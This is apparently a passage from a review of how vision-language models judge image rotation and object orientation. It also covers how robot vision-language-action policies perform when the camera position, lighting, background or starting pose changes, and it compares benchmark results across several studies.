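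Niu and colleagues found that adding captions, depth maps or object outlines brought little consistent improvement. Asking Gemini Flash to reason step by step raised its accuracy at 90 degrees from 30% to 63% but lowered it at 270 degrees from 44% to 19%, so the model had mostly switched its preferred answer. Fine-tuning on other photographs greatly improved the recognition of upside-down pictures, but whenever accuracy rose at 90 degrees it fell at 270 degrees, and vice versa.

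Voting worked better for the weaker models. It relies on models recognising upright photographs well. Suppose a photograph is turned by 90 degrees. Turning it by another 270 degrees makes it upright, so the model answers "0", and subtracting the added 270 degrees gives the original angle of 90. The program does this for all four added turns and takes the most common result. This requires four answers per photograph and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

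Training on mirror images may be part of the cause, although this explanation does not come from the paper and would need testing. Common data augmentation trains a network to treat mirror images as equivalent. A photograph turned 90 degrees to the left looks, when mirrored, like an ordinary scene turned 90 degrees to the right, so this training would remove much of the information that separates 90 from 270 degrees. Upright and upside-down pictures would still be easy to tell apart, because an upside-down photograph stays upside down when mirrored.

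A small test from October 2026 suggests that newer models are better at a related task, finding the front of an object. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, needed models to do this for a program that places a virtual camera around household appliances. They showed models ten appliances and 58 of their parts, each from six sides, and asked which side was the front and which was the top. GPT-5.4 found the front in 93% of the 68 cases and GPT-4o in 56%. Both found the top in over 90%.

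The test used only ten appliances, so the exact percentages could easily change on another set, though the difference between the models is large. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would do well on RotBench, where a model gets a single picture and has to say which way it is turned. A model that sees all six sides can instead look for the one with the dial or the handle.

### Robot policies

A robot has to locate an object as well as identify it. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements for a robot arm. Developers often build one by training a vision-language model further on recorded demonstrations, and call the resulting controller a policy. In LIBERO, a common test, a simulated arm carries out tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many policies succeed in more than 95% of attempts, but the test scenes closely resemble the training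 ones.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven properties of these scenes one at a time and tested ten policies. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on six newer policies. The table gives the average success rates.

| What changed | How | Fei and colleagues, ten policies | Wang and colleagues, six policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Standard LIBERO | 90.6% | 97.4% |
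| Outside camera | Up to twice as far away, moved around the scene, or tilted by 2° to 10° | 28.5% | 58.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | Different joint angles | 30.5% | 60.4% |
| Image noise | Blur and similar distortions | 50.8% | 82.5% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 60.9% | 80.0% |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 61.0% | 95.4% |
| Instruction | Longer or indirect wording | 65.3% | 84.3% |
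| Background | New wall or table textures | 67.5% | 87.8% |

Moving the camera lowered average success the most in both studies. Changing the robot's starting pose was almost as harmful, and it was more harmful than moving the camera for five of the ten earlier policies. As in the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, the ranking depends on how far each property changed. Moving the camera a few centimetres would do less harm than placing it at twice the distance.

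Success on the standard tasks predicted robustness poorly. Among the newer policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest standard score, 98.1%, and the lowest score with a moved camera, 40.2%. Only three of the six runs met Wang and colleagues' strictest standard for reproducing a policy's official set-up, and the Xiaomi-Robotics-0 run was not among them. But the scores of those three runs also differed from one another much more under changed conditions than on the standard tasks.

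Some of the earlier policies seem to have memorised where to reach. Several still performed well when Fei and colleagues added extra objects to the table, but their success rates dropped sharply when the target was in a different place. The instruction also had little effect on many of the policies. One version of OpenVLA, a widely used open policy, did almost as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell to nearly zero, and the arm often still reached for the soup.

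Combined changes hurt one robot policy more than the separate results predict. Across six kinds of change, its success rate under two changes at once was lower than the product of its success rates under each alone. In Abbas and Deny's tests, by contrast, most networks' accuracy on small, rotated objects was close to the product of their accuracies on small objects and on rotated objects.

### Are light and background harmless?

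The newer policies were hardly affected by the light, but the older ones varied widely, with success rates in altered light from 4% to 92%. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which use only an outside camera, scored between 4% and 31%. Policies that also have a camera on the robot's wrist usually did much better, probably because its close-up view changes less with the lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three of these policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero.

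Both sets of results come from the same simulated scenes, so they are not independent. *RoboLab*, a simulator test by Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), provides separate evidence because its policies had trained only on real robots. On two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl, the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts under four kinds of lighting and in 85% to 88% with new backgrounds or table textures. Its success rate was 85% when the outside camera was moved and 60% when the wrist camera was moved.

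Yang and colleagues conclude that the policies are robust to lighting, but their figures support this mainly for π0.5. An older policy, π0, succeeded in 70% of attempts in dim light but in 7% or less under coloured light, strong shadows and overexposure. Each condition had few attempts, and with ten attempts at one task, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 30 points, so only the large differences are informative.

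*Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on a real robot arm and found that the background can matter a great deal. The tasks were putting food in a basket, placing a pen in a drawer, pouring water and shelving a book. Each policy had learned every task from 50 demonstrations under one set of visual conditions. The researchers then changed the tablecloth, the brightness of the light or the colour of the objects. Each figure below comes from 80 attempts.

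| Policy | Usual conditions | New tablecloth | New light | New object colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-ACT | 23.8% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| π0 | 38.8% | 13.8% | 17.5% | 26.3% |
| Mask World Model | 67.5% | 27.5% | 56.3% | 42.5% |

An unfamiliar tablecloth cut GE-ACT's successes from 19 to 3. GE-ACT was already a weak policy, but the strongest one also lost more than half of its successes, even though Lou and colleagues had designed it to resist such changes. Most video-based policies learn to predict the next camera images, while theirs learns to predict the future outlines of the robot and the objects, which leave out texture and lighting.

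The camera stayed fixed in this study, so the results can't show whether a new tablecloth hurts performance more than a new viewpoint. The study also doesn't explain why backgrounds mattered so much more than they did in the simulators. Possible reasons are the small number of demonstrations and the fact that a tablecloth surrounds every object the arm has to grasp. Changes in lighting and background are mostly harmless to strong policies in simulation, but this may not be true for a robot that has learned a task from a few dozen examples on one table.

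### Why a moved camera harms action more than naming

The name of an object stays the same when the camera moves, so a classifier can succeed by ignoring the change. A robot policy has to account for it. Suppose a camera one metre above a table points straight down at a mug. If someone tilts the camera by 5 degrees, the mug appears where an object

100 cm × tan 5° ≈ 8.7 cm

to one side used to appear. To a classifier this is a small shift. A policy that has learned to convert positions in the picture into positions on the table would reach almost 9 cm to the side and close its gripper on nothing. In LIBERO-Plus, the tilt alone is as much as 10 degrees, which would correspond to about 18 cm in this example.

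Reaching therefore requires features that change predictably with the camera's position, and a way to work out where the camera is. Wang and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. A change of light or background does not move any object, so the correct movement stays the same, and a policy that has inherited good visual features can often work as before.

A policy can partly avoid the problem by comparing the gripper with the object as the arm moves. A wrist camera makes this easier because it travels with the gripper, so its view does not depend on where the outside camera stands. In LIBERO-Plus, when the outside camera was moved, a version of OpenVLA with a wrist camera succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 17% for a version without one. The explanation also fits RoboLab, where moving the wrist camera did more harm than moving the outside one. But a wrist camera is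 not always enough, since π0 normally has one and still managed only 16% in LIBERO-Plus.

Errors also accumulate when a robot makes a series of decisions, rather than a single one as a classifier does. If a task takes four decisions and each is right 90% of the time, all four are right about 66% of the time. At 80% per decision, this falls to about 41%. Robots can correct some mistakes along the way, so success rates on real tasks are higher than this.

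Jia and colleagues tested how well three vision-language models could read and adjust controls on the same appliances. In the reading test, the models had to identify the setting of a control, such as an oven knob, from a picture. In the adjustment test, they had to bring a control to a target setting by answering "increase", "decrease" or "stop", with a new picture after each step. Replacing a fixed camera with one that moved to give a clear view of the relevant part raised average reading accuracy from 51% to 69%, and success at adjusting from 31% to 66%. The better camera mainly made small markings easier to see, so this is not a test of unfamiliar viewpoints, but it shows how much a poor view can lower a model's success when it has to act on what it sees.

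More varied training can teach a policy to handle a moved camera. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes and fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA on them. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. The same program generated both the training and test variations, so the gain may be smaller for camera positions that the program would not generate.
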